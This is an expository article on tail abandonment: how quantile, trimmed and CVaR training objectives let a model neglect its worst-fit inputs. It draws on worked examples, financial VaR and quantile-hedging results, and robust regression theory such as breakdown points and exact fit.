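# Tail abandonment when models are trained on quantile or trimmed objectives

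## What quantile and trimmed objectives leave out

Tail abandonment is a failure in which a machine-learning model does well on most inputs but poorly on a small share of them, because its training objective leaves the largest errors out of the score. Errors on that small share can then grow without limit without changing the score. There is still a good reason to use such objectives. The largest errors often come from bad data, such as a mistyped number or a wrong label, and fitting bad data makes the model worse on other inputs.

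A loss is a number that measures how bad a model's output is on a single input. For numerical predictions, it is usually the squared distance from the correct value. A model's losses across all inputs form its loss distribution. Comparing two loss distributions rarely yields an obvious winner, since one model may do better on common inputs and the other on rare ones. The designer therefore has to pick a rule that turns the whole distribution into one number, and the learner, the program that searches for a model, tries to make that number as low as possible. Holland and Tanabe (2021), in *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, call this number a "one-number summary". The usual summary is the mean, and they find little reason for this choice besides technical convenience and precedent.

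### The objectives as weights on sorted losses

Sort a model's losses on $n$ inputs so that $\ell_{(1)} \le \ell_{(2)} \le \dots \le \ell_{(n)}$. The mean and its main rivals are all weighted sums of this list,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\ell_{(i)}, \qquad a_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = 1,$$

in which the weight depends on the rank of a loss and on nothing else. Puerto and Torrejon (2024), in *A fresh view on Least Quantile of Squares Regression*, write seven classical regression methods as rows of weights in this way. For a whole population an integral replaces the sum:

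$$\int_0^1 \psi(p)\,q(p)\,dp, \qquad q(p)=\min\{t : \Pr(\ell \le t)\ge p\}.$$

Here $q(p)$, the $p$-quantile, is the loss that a share $p$ of inputs do not exceed, and $\psi$ is a weight curve with total area 1. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, use this formula for every score they study and change only the curve. For the mean, the curve is flat, $\psi(p)=1$, and each of the $n$ losses has weight $1/n$.

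The quantile objective is $q(\beta)$ itself, for a chosen share $\beta$ such as 90%. In finance this level is called value-at-risk (VaR), which Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, define as the lowest amount that the loss will not exceed with probability $\beta$. The objective's weight curve is a single spike at rank $\beta n$, so every other loss has zero weight. Losses below the spike still cannot rise past $q(\beta)$ without raising it, but the losses above it, which make up the tail, can grow without changing the objective.

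The trimmed objective drops a chosen share of the highest losses, the ignored fraction, and averages the rest. If it keeps $k=\beta n$ losses, the score is

$$T_\beta=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ell_{(i)},$$

and the weight curve sits at $1/\beta$ up to the cut and at zero beyond it. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, omit the division, which rescales the score and leaves the best model unchanged. Their example also shows what to do when the cut falls inside a value. With ten equally likely losses and $\beta=0.63$, the six lowest count in full and the seventh counts for three tenths.

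Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, averages the losses on the other side of the cut:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta=\frac{1}{1-\beta}\int_\beta^1 q(p)\,dp.$$

For the worst 10% the weight is zero up to the 90% mark and ten beyond it, so a loss in the tail counts ten times as much as it does under the mean. Labels vary. Rockafellar and Uryasev would write $\beta=0.90$ for this case, while Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, name the size of the tail and write $\tau=0.1$. The mean splits exactly into the trimmed objective and CVaR:

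$$\text{mean}=\beta\,T_\beta+(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta.$$

Trimming amounts to deleting the second term, though a hybrid objective can put back some cost for the tail.

CVaR has a practical advantage over the quantile. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta=\min_v\Big\{v+\tfrac{1}{1-\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell-v,\,0)\big]\Big\},$$

an expression that is convex in the model's parameters whenever the loss is. A convex function has no false minima for a search to get stuck in. The quantile objective generally lacks this property, and even for fitting a straight line through points in many dimensions the exact minimum is NP-hard to find, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

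A coverage target is a requirement, where the objectives above are scores: at least a share $\beta$ of cases must have a loss no higher than a fixed standard $t$. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, set out the equivalence

$$\Pr(\ell\le t)\ge\beta \iff q(\beta)\le t,$$

so a coverage target is a limit on the quantile, with the same spike for a weight curve. Counting the cases that miss the standard comes close to this. Each miss costs one unit whether it is narrow or enormous, which makes the count a simple capped loss, a loss of the form $\min(\ell, c)$ that stops growing at a ceiling $c$.

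All of these formulas weight each loss by its rank, and the model's parameters determine which inputs get which rank. Minimizing a trimmed score therefore also means searching for the inputs whose removal lowers it most, and there are proofs that the best solution can sacrifice exactly the cases with the largest losses.

### One prediction for two groups

Suppose a model must give everyone the same prediction $w$. The correct value is 0 for 95% of people and 10 for the other 5%. Under squared loss, the majority's loss is $w^2$ and the minority's is $(w-10)^2$.

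The mean loss is $0.95w^2+0.05(w-10)^2$. Its slope, $2w-1$, is zero at $w=0.5$. At that point, the majority has a loss of 0.25 and the minority has a loss of 90.25.

When $w$ is below 5, the majority has the smaller loss. Since the majority makes up more than 90% of people, the 90% quantile of the loss is $w^2$, which doesn't depend on the minority's loss. Above 5 the quantile is still $w^2$, which by then exceeds 25, so the best prediction is $w=0$. The 10%-trimmed mean gives the same prediction, because near $w=0$ the lowest 90% of losses all belong to the majority. Under both objectives, the minority's loss is 100.

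For $w$ up to 5, the worst 10% consists of the minority's 5% and another 5% from the majority, so CVaR is $\tfrac12\big[(w-10)^2+w^2\big]$, which falls until $w=5$. Beyond that point the worst 10% are all majority and CVaR rises. The minimum is therefore at $w=5$, where everyone has a loss of 25. Sarykalin and colleagues warn that CVaR is not, in general, the average of all losses at or above the quantile, because one may have to divide a block of tied losses. Here the majority's losses are tied, so for any $w$ below 5 that average would include the entire population and equal the mean.

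Now move the minority's correct value from 10 to 1,000 and run the four objectives again.

| Objective | Weight on sorted losses | Best $w$ | Loss of the 95% | Loss of the 5% | Best $w$, minority at 1,000 | Loss of the 5%, minority at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | equal throughout | 0.5 | 0.25 | 90.25 | 50 | 902,500 |
| 90% quantile | all at the 90% mark | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
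| 10%-trimmed mean | equal up to 90%, then zero | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | zero up to 90%, then tenfold | 5 | 25 | 25 | 500 | 250,000 |

The quantile and trimmed rows give $w=0$ both times, and both scores stay at zero even though the minority's loss rises ten-thousandfold. A coverage target does no better. If the rule is that 90% of people must have a loss of at most 1, every prediction from −1 to 1 passes, including −1, which is worse for the minority than $w=0$.

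Group size also matters, but growing just past the ignored fraction can help a group a lot under one objective and almost not at all under the other. Suppose the minority grows from 5% to 11%, just over the ignored fraction, and its correct value is 10 again. The 90% quantile can no longer leave out the whole minority, so the best $w$ jumps from 0 to 5. Under the trimmed mean, only one percentage point of the minority enters the average, so the best $w$ rises to only about 0.11 and the minority's loss is still about 98.

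CVaR has drawbacks too. At $w=5$ the average loss is 25, compared with 4.75 under the mean and 5 at $w=0$. CVaR can also distort a model's stated probabilities. In an example from Löhr and colleagues, two outcomes have true probabilities of 80% and 20%, but a forecaster who counts only the part of the loss above a set threshold does best by reporting roughly 61% and 39%.

### Quantile regression is a different thing

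The names invite a confusion. Quantile regression, which Koenker and Bassett introduced in 1978, predicts a quantile of an outcome: the income that 90% of households with given characteristics stay below, for instance. It minimises the sum of a lopsided loss called the pinball loss. With $r$ for the true value minus the prediction,

$$\rho_\tau(r)=\begin{cases}\tau r & \text{if } r\ge 0,\\ (\tau-1)\,r & \text{if } r<0.\end{cases}$$

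A quantile objective minimises a quantile of the model's own losses, so the size of the losses beyond that quantile has no effect on it. In quantile regression, by contrast, every error adds to the total loss in proportion to its size, so a very bad prediction raises the total. At $\tau=0.9$, a prediction that is too low is penalised nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount.

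In the two-group example, quantile regression and minimising the 90% quantile of the losses both happen to give $w=0$, because 90% of people have a correct value of 0 or less. But when the minority's correct value rises from 10 to 1,000, the average pinball loss at $w=0$ rises from 0.45 to 45, while the quantile objective stays at zero. At the 97% level, with the minority's correct value at 10, quantile regression predicts 10, the 97% quantile of the correct values, whereas minimising the 97% quantile of the losses gives 5.

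Paper titles and finance vocabulary make it easier to confuse quantile objectives with quantile regression. *Least quantile regression via modern optimization* (Bertsimas and Mazumder, 2013) has "quantile regression" in its title but minimises the $q$-th smallest error, which is a quantile objective. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes a network that uses quantile regression at $\tau=0.05$ to estimate the value-at-risk (VaR) of financial returns. Training on a quantile objective instead reduces the VaR of the model's own losses.

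### When the tail is bad data

Suppose the 5% are typing errors, and the correct value for everyone is 0. Then $w=0$ is exactly right, and the objectives that ignore the 5% are the only ones in the table that produce it. The mean is off by 0.5 and CVaR by 5. If the mistyped value were 1,000, the mean would be off by 50 and CVaR by 500.

Statisticians call such examples contamination, meaning data that do not come from the distribution of interest, and studied them long before machine learning researchers did. Bertsimas and Mazumder note that a single outlier can move an ordinary least-squares fit arbitrarily far. The standard measure of resistance is the breakdown point, the share of bad data needed to move an estimate that way. It is zero for least squares on a large sample and 50%, the highest possible, for least median of squares, which is the quantile objective with $\beta$ at one half.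 In *Learning Bounds for Risk-sensitive Learning*, Lee, Park and Shin (2020) prove that a small amount of contamination at one extreme point can raise the mean loss without bound, but that its effect on the trimmed objective is bounded. They also show that a popular method for handling wrong labels, in which two networks train together and each passes the other its lowest-loss examples, amounts to a trimmed objective.

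Trimming can work very well when the data are known to contain errors. *Disciplined Nonlinear Programming* (2026) flipped the labels of 1% of the samples and fitted a trimmed classifier that kept the equivalent of 95% of them. Every flipped sample ended with a weight of zero, and the classifier got 98.4% of test cases right. So about four fifths of what the method dropped had correct labels, which did no visible harm here. CVaR can instead put too much weight on the distance to outliers, which is why CVaR training struggled in *Super-Level-Set Regression* (2026), where the aim was a low median error under lopsided noise.

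Sarykalin and colleagues write that VaR's indifference to losses beyond it "can be both good and bad", depending on the user's objectives, and that CVaR is only as good as the user's knowledge of the tail. In *LWCal* (2026), which concerns adjusting a classifier's probabilities with partly mislabelled data, keeping 80–90% of the points worked better than keeping all of them. But the result was sensitive to the cutoff, and hard trimming could discard legitimate hard examples, which cannot be identified from their losses alone.

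### The mean as a baseline

Most of the minority's loss of 100 in this example comes from using one prediction for two groups of very unequal size, and trimming adds only a small part. The minority's loss is already 90.25 under the mean, and Holland and Tanabe list poor results for under-represented groups among the known faults of training on averages. The worst-group loss, the highest average loss among a set of defined groups, is 90.25 for the mean, 100 for the quantile and trimmed objectives, and 25 for CVaR. If the minority's correct value is a distance $d$ from the majority's, the minority's loss is $0.9025d^2$ under the mean and $d^2$ under trimming, about 11% more however large $d$ is.

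The mean and trimmed objectives differ when the model can tell the groups apart and make a separate prediction for each. If the model predicts 0 for the majority, changing its prediction for the minority from 0 to 10 lowers the mean score from 5 to 0, so training on the mean favors this change. The trimmed score is 0 once the majority's prediction is right, and it stays 0 whether the model predicts 10, 0, or minus a million for the minority.

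## Proofs that an optimiser gives up the costliest cases

When the model in the two-group example can make a separate prediction for each group, the trimmed objective gives the learner no incentive to make the minority's prediction better or worse. This is indifference, and what happens in the tail depends on things outside the objective, such as where training started. With one shared prediction, the trimmed score improves as $w$ moves from 0.5 to 0, further from the minority's correct value. This is sacrifice, where the groups compete for something and the learner gains by taking it from the tail.

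Any positive weight on the tail's loss removes indifference, but preventing sacrifice requires a weight large enough to outweigh the reduction in loss elsewhere. Suppose the designer adds one hundredth of the minority's loss to the trimmed score. If the predictions are separate, the best prediction for the minority becomes 10, and its loss drops to zero. If the prediction is shared, the learner minimises $w^2+0.01(w-10)^2$. The best $w$ is about 0.1, and the minority's loss is still about 98.

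Sometimes neither sacrifice nor indifference does any harm. If one model can fit all the inputs at once, worsening the tail gains nothing. Indifference can remain, because the objective may still give the model no reason to fit the ignored inputs. It disappears when getting the counted inputs right also gets the ignored ones right. For example, if all outcomes lie exactly on a straight line and the model is a straight line, any nine tenths of the points determine the line, so the model also fits the ignored tenth. A model that memorises each input separately can fit them all without sacrificing any, but its answers on the ignored tenth could be anything.

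### Competition for a fixed budget

The scarce resource may be a model's parameters, the time of the people who label its data, or money. For example, a team might divide a budget of 10 units between the common 90% of inputs and a rare 10%, where each group's loss is 1 divided by the units it gets. The mean loss is lowest with 7.5 units for the common inputs and 2.5 for the rare ones, which gives losses of 0.13 and 0.40. The 10%-trimmed mean is lowest when the common inputs get all 10 units, which reduces their loss from 0.13 to 0.10 but sends the loss on the rare inputs to infinity.

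A coverage target can also lead a team to give up the hardest cases. Suppose a team has to bring a model up to a fixed standard on three groups of inputs. The common inputs make up 90% of the total and need 8 units of effort, a routine 5% needs 2 units, and a high-stakes 5% needs 6. If the target is 95%, the team must cover the common inputs and one of the small groups. Adding the routine group brings the total effort to 10 units, while adding the high-stakes group brings it to 14, so the team meets the target with the least effort by leaving out the high-stakes group.

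| Group | Share of inputs | Effort needed | Percentage points covered per unit | The same, if a high-stakes failure counts 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 8 | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| Routine | 5% | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| High-stakes | 5% | 6 | 0.83 | 83 |

That calculation did not include the harm from each failure, so the answer would be 10 units whether a failure in the high-stakes group was a hundred or a million times as harmful as a routine one. A team that ranked the groups by harm avoided per unit of effort would start with the high-stakes group.

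If the team had already used 16 units to cover everyone, it could withdraw 6 of them and still meet the target. If the team can cover cases one at a time, raising the target helps only in proportion to the increase. A 96% target requires 11.2 units and covers a fifth of the high-stakes group.

Under this target, a group is at risk of being dropped when it needs a lot of effort for its size, whether or not its cases are high-stakes. If the high-stakes group needed only 1 unit of effort, the team would cover it and drop the routine group. If the high-effort 5% turned out to be mislabelled data, leaving it out would be the right decision.

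### Quantile hedging

Finance has a general version of this calculation. At a future date, the seller of an option owes an amount $H$ that depends on how a share price moves. In a complete market, where trading can reproduce any payoff, the seller can buy a full hedge, which is a trading strategy that ends with at least $H$ in every possible state of the world. Föllmer and Leukert (1999), in *Quantile Hedging*, asked how much the seller can save by accepting a small probability $\varepsilon$ of falling short.

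They first prove that the seller only has to choose a set $A$ of states in which to cover the debt in full, and can hold nothing for the rest. The problem is then

$$\min_A\ \mathbb{E}^*[H\,\mathbf{1}_A]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(A)\ge 1-\varepsilon,$$

where $\mathbf{1}_A$ is 1 in the chosen states and 0 elsewhere, and $\mathbb{E}^*$ is an average that weights states by market prices instead of by their real probabilities. Each state now has a probability and a cost. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, gives the solution: rank the states by probability gained per unit of cost, and cover them from the top until the total probability reaches $1-\varepsilon$. In its original setting the lemma finds the test that detects an effect most often for a given rate of false alarms. In the hedging problem, cost takes the place of false alarms.

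*Quantile hedging for basket derivatives* (Barski, 2018) gives a short proof by swapping states. Let $c$ be the cost per unit of probability at the cut-off, and compare the ranked set with any other set that meets the target. Every state the other set adds costs more than $c$ per unit of probability, and every state it drops costs at most $c$. The other set has at least as much total probability, so it costs at least as much. The effort example is the same problem with three states.

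In one example from Föllmer and Leukert, the seller of a call option, which gives the buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price, can cut the cost of hedging to 75% of the full price by accepting failure in 1% of cases. Accepting failure in 5% of cases cuts it to 49%, and 10% cuts it to 33%. The seller is left uncovered when the share price ends highest, which is when the seller owes the most. Barski (2018), in *On the shortfall risk control*, points out that the shortfall then has no upper limit, so any seller, however wealthy, faces some chance of ruin. He proposes capping the shortfall as an extra condition.

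However, the abandoned states can form a band in the middle of the price range instead of lying at the extreme. This happens when the share's expected growth rate exceeds the square of its volatility, because very high prices are then likely enough to be worth covering.

Föllmer and Leukert acknowledge that their criterion depends only on the probability of a shortfall and not on its size. Bouchard's lecture notes, *Portfolio management under risk contraints* (2010), compare it with a criterion under which the seller minimises the average of a convex function of the shortfall, so that large shortfalls count more than proportionally. The all-or-nothing pattern then disappears, because the seller accepts some shortfall in every state where there is a debt to pay, and a larger one where cover is more expensive.

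### An investor with a value-at-risk limit

The option seller in quantile hedging has no goal besides the success rate and its cost. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, study an investor who also values wealth for its own sake, and who has to obey a VaR limit while pursuing it. The investor starts with wealth $W_0$, trades until a final date, and chooses how much wealth $W$ to end up with in each state:

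$$\max_W\ \mathbb{E}[u(W)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\xi W]\le W_0,\qquad \Pr(W\ge F)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

The utility function $u$ has diminishing returns, so an extra dollar is worth more to a poor investor than to a rich one. The state price $\xi$ is what one unit of money in a given state costs today, per unit of that state's probability, on a scale where today's price is 1. It is high in bad times, when money is scarce. The last condition is a coverage target that requires final wealth to reach a floor $F$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, so $\alpha$ corresponds to the ignored fraction. Setting $\alpha=1$ removes the constraint, while $\alpha=0$ requires the investor to reach the floor in every state.

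The first proposition in the paper gives the best policy, which has three regions:

$$W=\begin{cases} I(y\xi) & \text{if } \xi<\xi_1 \quad\text{(good states)},\\ F & \text{if } \xi_1\le\xi<\xi_2 \quad\text{(intermediate states)},\\ I(y\xi) & \text{if } \xi\ge\xi_2 \quad\text{(bad states)}.\end{cases}$$

Here $I$ is the inverse of marginal utility $u'$, and $y$ is chosen so that the policy exactly uses up the budget. The lower boundary is $\xi_1=u'(F)/y$, and the upper boundary $\xi_2$ satisfies $\Pr(\xi>\xi_2)=\alpha$. The investor ends above the floor without insurance in good states, pays to finish exactly at the floor in intermediate states, and buys no insurance in bad states.

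The investor leaves the worst states uninsured for the same reason that the team left out the expensive 5%. The limit treats equally probable states alike, but lifting wealth to the floor costs most where $\xi$ is highest, so the investor saves most by leaving those states uninsured. Their total probability is exactly $\alpha$ whenever the limit has any effect, because leaving out less than $\alpha$ would mean paying for expensive insurance that the limit does not require. The threshold $\xi_2$ therefore depends only on $\alpha$ and the distribution of state prices, so investors with the same limit leave the same states uninsured, however cautious they are.

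One of the paper's examples shows how much wealth the investor has in each region. The investor has logarithmic utility, starting wealth of 1, a floor of 0.9, a one-year horizon and a permitted failure rate of 1%. The boundaries are $\xi_1=0.99$ and $\xi_2=2.23$. For these market conditions, *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2013) gives $y$ as 1 with no limit, 1.12 with the VaR limit and 1.15 with a floor in every state. Under logarithmic utility $I(y\xi)=1/(y\xi)$, which gives the final wealth in one sample state from each region.

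| Region | Probability under the VaR limit | Sample $\xi$ | Wealth, no limit | Wealth, VaR limit | Wealth, floor in every state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 62% | 0.7 | 1.43 | 1.28 | 1.24 |
| Intermediate | 37% | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Bad | 1% | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.90 |

Insuring the intermediate states costs money, and the budget is fixed, so $y$ rises from 1 to 1.12 and wealth falls by about 11% in all the other states. The investor therefore sacrifices the worst states, ending up poorer in them than if there had been no limit. At $\xi_2$, final wealth drops from 0.90 straight to 0.40, and it never falls between those values.

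Proposition 2 turns this into a result about expected losses. It assumes constant relative risk aversion, which means that the investor's attitude to a given percentage loss does not change with wealth, and it assumes that the interest rate and the market's reward for risk are constant. Write $G=I(y\xi_2)$ for the bottom of the gap, 0.40 in the example. Then the expected loss below that level,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(G-W)\,\mathbf{1}_{\{W\le G\}}\big],$$

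is at least as large under the VaR limit as with no limit, and the same is true when state prices weight the losses. In the example it more than doubles, from about 0.0002 to about 0.0005 of starting wealth.

The result depends heavily on the choice of $G$. Measured from the floor of 0.9, the expected loss in the same example is about 0.051 without the VaR limit and about 0.005 with it, because the limit reduces the share of cases that end below the floor from about 28% to 1%. The limit therefore prevents many moderate losses but makes the few largest ones larger. Whether that is worse overall depends on how much weight very large losses deserve.

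The limit can also encourage gambling before the final date. Basak and Shapiro find that when $\xi$ is close to $\xi_2$, the investor holds more stock than they would without the limit. A rise in the market would lift final wealth to the floor, and the limit already permits the loss if the market falls.

### A limit on expected losses

As an alternative, Basak and Shapiro replace the limit on the probability of a loss with a limit on its expected size:

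$$\mathbb{E}\big[\xi\,(F-W)\,\mathbf{1}_{\{W\le F\}}\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is an amount of money in today's prices. The best policy again has three regions, and the investor still ends below the floor in the worst states because full insurance is still most expensive there. But every dollar added in a bad state now helps to satisfy the limit, so partial insurance is worth buying. Final wealth in the bad states is higher than with no limit, and the gap in the outcomes disappears. In exchange, the investor has lower wealth in good states.

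To see how much difference this makes, the paper compares losses across the states that the VaR investor leaves uninsured. It divides the VaR investor's losses there by those of the investor with the expected-loss limit, measuring both from the floor. The calculation covers 81 combinations of risk aversion, permitted failure rate, loss limit and horizon. The ratio runs from 1.01 to about 16, and in 40 of the 81 combinations it is at least 2. Basak and Shapiro describe a range of 2 to 10 as typical of many realistic scenarios. These are the ratios for a one-year horizon and a loss limit of 1% of starting wealth:

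| Relative risk aversion | 1% permitted failure rate | 2.5% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

The ratio grows with the ignored fraction and shrinks as the investor's risk aversion rises. At a risk aversion of 2, the ratio reaches 2 in only 3 of the 27 combinations. The ratio also depends heavily on how strict the alternative is. With a risk aversion of 1, a 5% failure rate and a one-year horizon, it is 9.9 for a loss limit of 0.5% and 2.6 for a limit of 2%.

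According to a note under the same table, the VaR investor's losses in these states are only 1% to 10% larger than those of an investor with no limit. Most of the twofold to tenfold difference therefore comes from the protection that an expected-loss limit adds, rather than from damage that the VaR limit does. Similarly, in the two-group example, most of the minority's loss was already there under the mean.

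### Other preferences, price jumps and whole markets

The three regions also appear in other models, such as the one in *Optimal investment under partial information and robust VaR-type constraint* (2022), where the investor cannot observe everything about the market. The investor leaves the same states uninsured whether risk aversion is 2 or 3, with the boundary at 1.91 in both cases, but keeps more wealth in those states when risk aversion is higher.

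The size of the losses changes much more if the decision-maker has nothing to gain from wealth in bad states. *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk- and Expected Shortfall-based risk measures* (2020) considers a company whose owners have limited liability, so they cannot lose more than they put in. The company's final wealth is zero in the worst states with or without a risk limit. A VaR limit still makes complete default less likely, but an expected-shortfall limit is equivalent to it, so replacing the quantile with a tail average makes no difference here.

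Li, Lyu and Wei (2026), in *Non-concave Corporate Management with Option Incentives under Value-at-Risk Constraint*, reach a similar result for a manager who receives a fixed salary and stock options. The options pay nothing if the firm's value ends below a set price, so the manager gains nothing by preserving value below it, and the firm is worth zero in the worst states. A VaR limit with a low or moderate floor generally makes bankruptcy less likely, and the manager works harder when the limit has an effect. A sufficiently high floor can make bankruptcy more likely, because keeping the firm at that floor in the intermediate states uses up value that would otherwise have kept it out of bankruptcy, at a lower level, in some of the bad states.

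In one case that Zhang and colleagues calculate, share prices can jump suddenly, and the market prices these jumps as if they were twice as frequent as they really are. This raises $\xi_2$ from 2.23 to 5.98. They conclude that jumps ease the problem, because before the final date the VaR investor is richer than the investor with no limit in more of the bad states. On the final date, however, $y$ is 1.34, so wealth in the uninsured states is about a quarter lower than with no limit, compared with 11% lower when there are no jumps. An investor who overlooks the jumps and keeps using 2.23 as the boundary leaves more than 1% of outcomes uninsured and unknowingly breaks the limit.

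The timing of the limit may also matter. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2008 model by Cuoco, He and Isaenko in which a VaR limit that the regulator keeps re-evaluating is not necessarily harmful. But Basak and Shapiro report that their policy keeps its structure when the limit applies repeatedly.

Researchers also disagree about what happens when many investors have VaR limits and their trades move prices. Basak and Shapiro find that the stock market becomes more volatile when it is falling and less volatile when it is rising, and suggest that this might help explain bank and hedge-fund losses in August 1998. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg (2002), in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, change the model so that the limit and the investment period end together, and find that VaR limits then usually reduce both volatility and the probability of severe losses. The limits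 can still make extreme losses more likely, typically when the permitted failure rate is high or investors prefer to spend their wealth early.

### What carries over to machine learning

A VaR limit is a coverage target, so the way it counts failures carries over exactly to model training. The budget constraint carries over only when a resource such as model capacity is scarce. If a model is large enough to fit every input, the remaining danger is that the objective doesn't reward reducing the loss on the worst cases.

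Other assumptions fit training less well. In a complete market, the investor can move money from any state to any other at a known price. A learner cannot shift accuracy between inputs as freely, because the same parameters affect many inputs, and training on common inputs may improve or reduce accuracy on rare ones. The proofs also describe the exact optimum, while training usually stops at an approximate solution. For quantile objectives, the exact optimum can be impossible to find in reasonable time. A real model may therefore give up fewer inputs than the objective permits, or different ones.

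The comparison also depends on what the optimiser maximises besides meeting the limit. For the investor in Basak and Shapiro's model, the value of an extra dollar grows without bound as wealth approaches zero, which is why losses in the bad states are only 1% to 10% larger than with no limit. The option seller in quantile hedging has no such motive and holds nothing in the uncovered states. A learner with only a trimmed objective is in the option seller's position, while one that minimises the mean loss subject to a coverage target is closer to the investor, because large losses still raise the mean.

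Finally, cost and harm go together in the investor's problem, since money is most expensive in the states where people need it most. In machine learning, the inputs that correspond to those expensive states are the ones hardest to fit. Some may be high-stakes cases, and others may be harmless oddities. Many may be contamination, which the designer wants left out, since a label that contradicts the rest of the data is hard to fit. The Neyman-Pearson argument applies to all of these inputs in the same way.

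## Why statistics alone cannot tell a minority from bad data

An input that a model fits badly may be an error or a correct record of something unusual. A dataset of 47 stars from the cluster CYG OB1 shows how correct records can end up in the ignored fraction. Most of these stars lie along a band called the main sequence, where hotter stars are brighter. Four are giants, which are cool but very bright. An ordinary least-squares line through all 47 slopes the wrong way because the giants pull it towards them. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) fits the same stars with least trimmed squares, the trimmed objective with squared errors. The new line follows the main sequence and stays far from the giants.

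Most people would call this the better line, but the measurements of the four giants are correct. *On minimum Bregman divergence inference* (2020) gets a similar line from two other robust methods and notes that the four stars are a second group, not recording errors. *A general framework for locating hyperplanes to fitting set of points* (2015) uses the same stars and describes the trimming level as a control over which data are "sacrificed" for a better fit.

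### The breakdown point

The main argument for trimming is that it raises the breakdown point, the share of bad data needed to move an estimate arbitrarily far, above the zero of ordinary least squares. For least trimmed squares that keeps $h$ of $n$ data points, Okuno and Yagishita (2023), in *Outlier-robust neural network training*, give it as

$$\frac{n-h+1}{n}.$$

If the objective ignores 10% of 100 points, ten bad points can do only limited damage. With eleven, at least one must count toward the score, and the damage can be arbitrarily large.

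In *Least Median of Squares Regression*, Rousseeuw (1984) proposed both least trimmed squares and least median of squares, which minimises the median squared error. In one test, he generated 30 good points around the line $y=x+2$ and added a cluster of 20 bad points away from it. Least squares gave a slope of −0.47. Least median of squares gave a slope of 0.97 and an intercept of 2.09, close to the true values of 1 and 2, and still fit the good points when there were 26 good points and 24 bad ones.

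In that test, good points had the largest errors from the least-squares line. The bad cluster had pulled the line so close to itself that its errors looked ordinary, an effect statisticians call masking. The giant stars have the same effect. A point's loss depends on the fitted model as well as the point, so dropping the points with the highest losses after an ordinary fit can remove the wrong ones.

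The breakdown point cannot go much above 50% because, as Rousseeuw explains, the good part of the sample cannot be distinguished from the bad part once more than half of it is bad. Below one half, the method treats the larger part as the good one. This is a convention, though a sensible one for measurement errors.

The usual formal setting is the contamination model, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964:

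$$P^{\star}=(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon Q.$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of interest, $Q$ is the contamination, $\varepsilon$ is its share, and $P^\star$ is the mixture the designer observes. $Q$ can be any distribution, so it can consist of typing errors, sabotage, or accurate records of people who differ from the majority. These accurate records count as contamination because the designer has defined the target as $P$.

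### The exact-fit property

The exact-fit property is a sharper result. If enough points lie exactly on one line, the estimator returns that line, whatever the other points are. Rousseeuw proved this for the median, and the same proof works for trimming. For example, suppose the objective averages the lowest 90 of 100 squared errors. If 90 of the points lie exactly on a line $L$, and no two of them share a horizontal position, the estimator returns $L$ wherever the other 10 points are.

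1. On $L$, the lowest 90 errors are all zero, so the score is zero. No score can be lower.
2. Any other line crosses $L$ at most once, so it passes through at most one of the 90 points.
3. Even if that other line also passes through all ten remaining points, it has only 11 errors of zero. At least 79 positive errors enter its score.
4. Every other line therefore has a higher score than $L$, and $L$ is the only solution.

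The proof uses the number of remaining points, ten, and never their values.

Now suppose the points are patients. For 90 of them, the right dose of a drug rises in a straight line with body weight. The other ten break the drug down slowly and need a tenth as much, but the model's only input is weight. Training on the trimmed objective fits the line for the 90, so the model gives the other ten patients ten times the dose they need. If they had needed a hundredth as much, the line would be the same and the score would still be zero. The theorem that guarantees the fit is robust to ten typing errors also guarantees this tail abandonment.

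A trimmed fit that can withstand more bad data can also disregard a larger minority. *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (Pitsoulis and Zioutas, 2018) defines the exact-fit point as the smallest share of points on a line that guarantees the estimator will return that line. Under mild conditions, this share and the breakdown point add up to one. If the designer raises the ignored fraction from 10% to 30%, the fit can withstand 30 bad points in 100, but it can also disregard 30 patients in 100.

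Their own method replaces the fixed fraction of ignored points with a fixed penalty for each deleted point, which amounts to capping each point's loss. This helps when the data are clean, because the method then deletes very little. But it sets the penalty from the typical error of the best-fitting half of the data. If the majority fits closely, the penalty is low, and the method can easily delete a minority with its own pattern, even one much larger than 10% of the data.

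In classification the arithmetic is simpler still. If a classifier gets a share $R$ of cases wrong and the designer may trim a share $\alpha$, Agulló Antolín, del Barrio and Loubes (2018), in *A data driven trimming procedure for robust classification*, show that the trimmed error is

$$R_\alpha=\frac{\max(R-\alpha,\,0)}{1-\alpha}.$$

A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time has a trimmed error of zero at $\alpha=10\%$, whether its errors are scattered or all fall on one group. One rule chooses $\alpha$ from the data, but it still removes the examples the classifier gets wrong, whatever the reason for the error.

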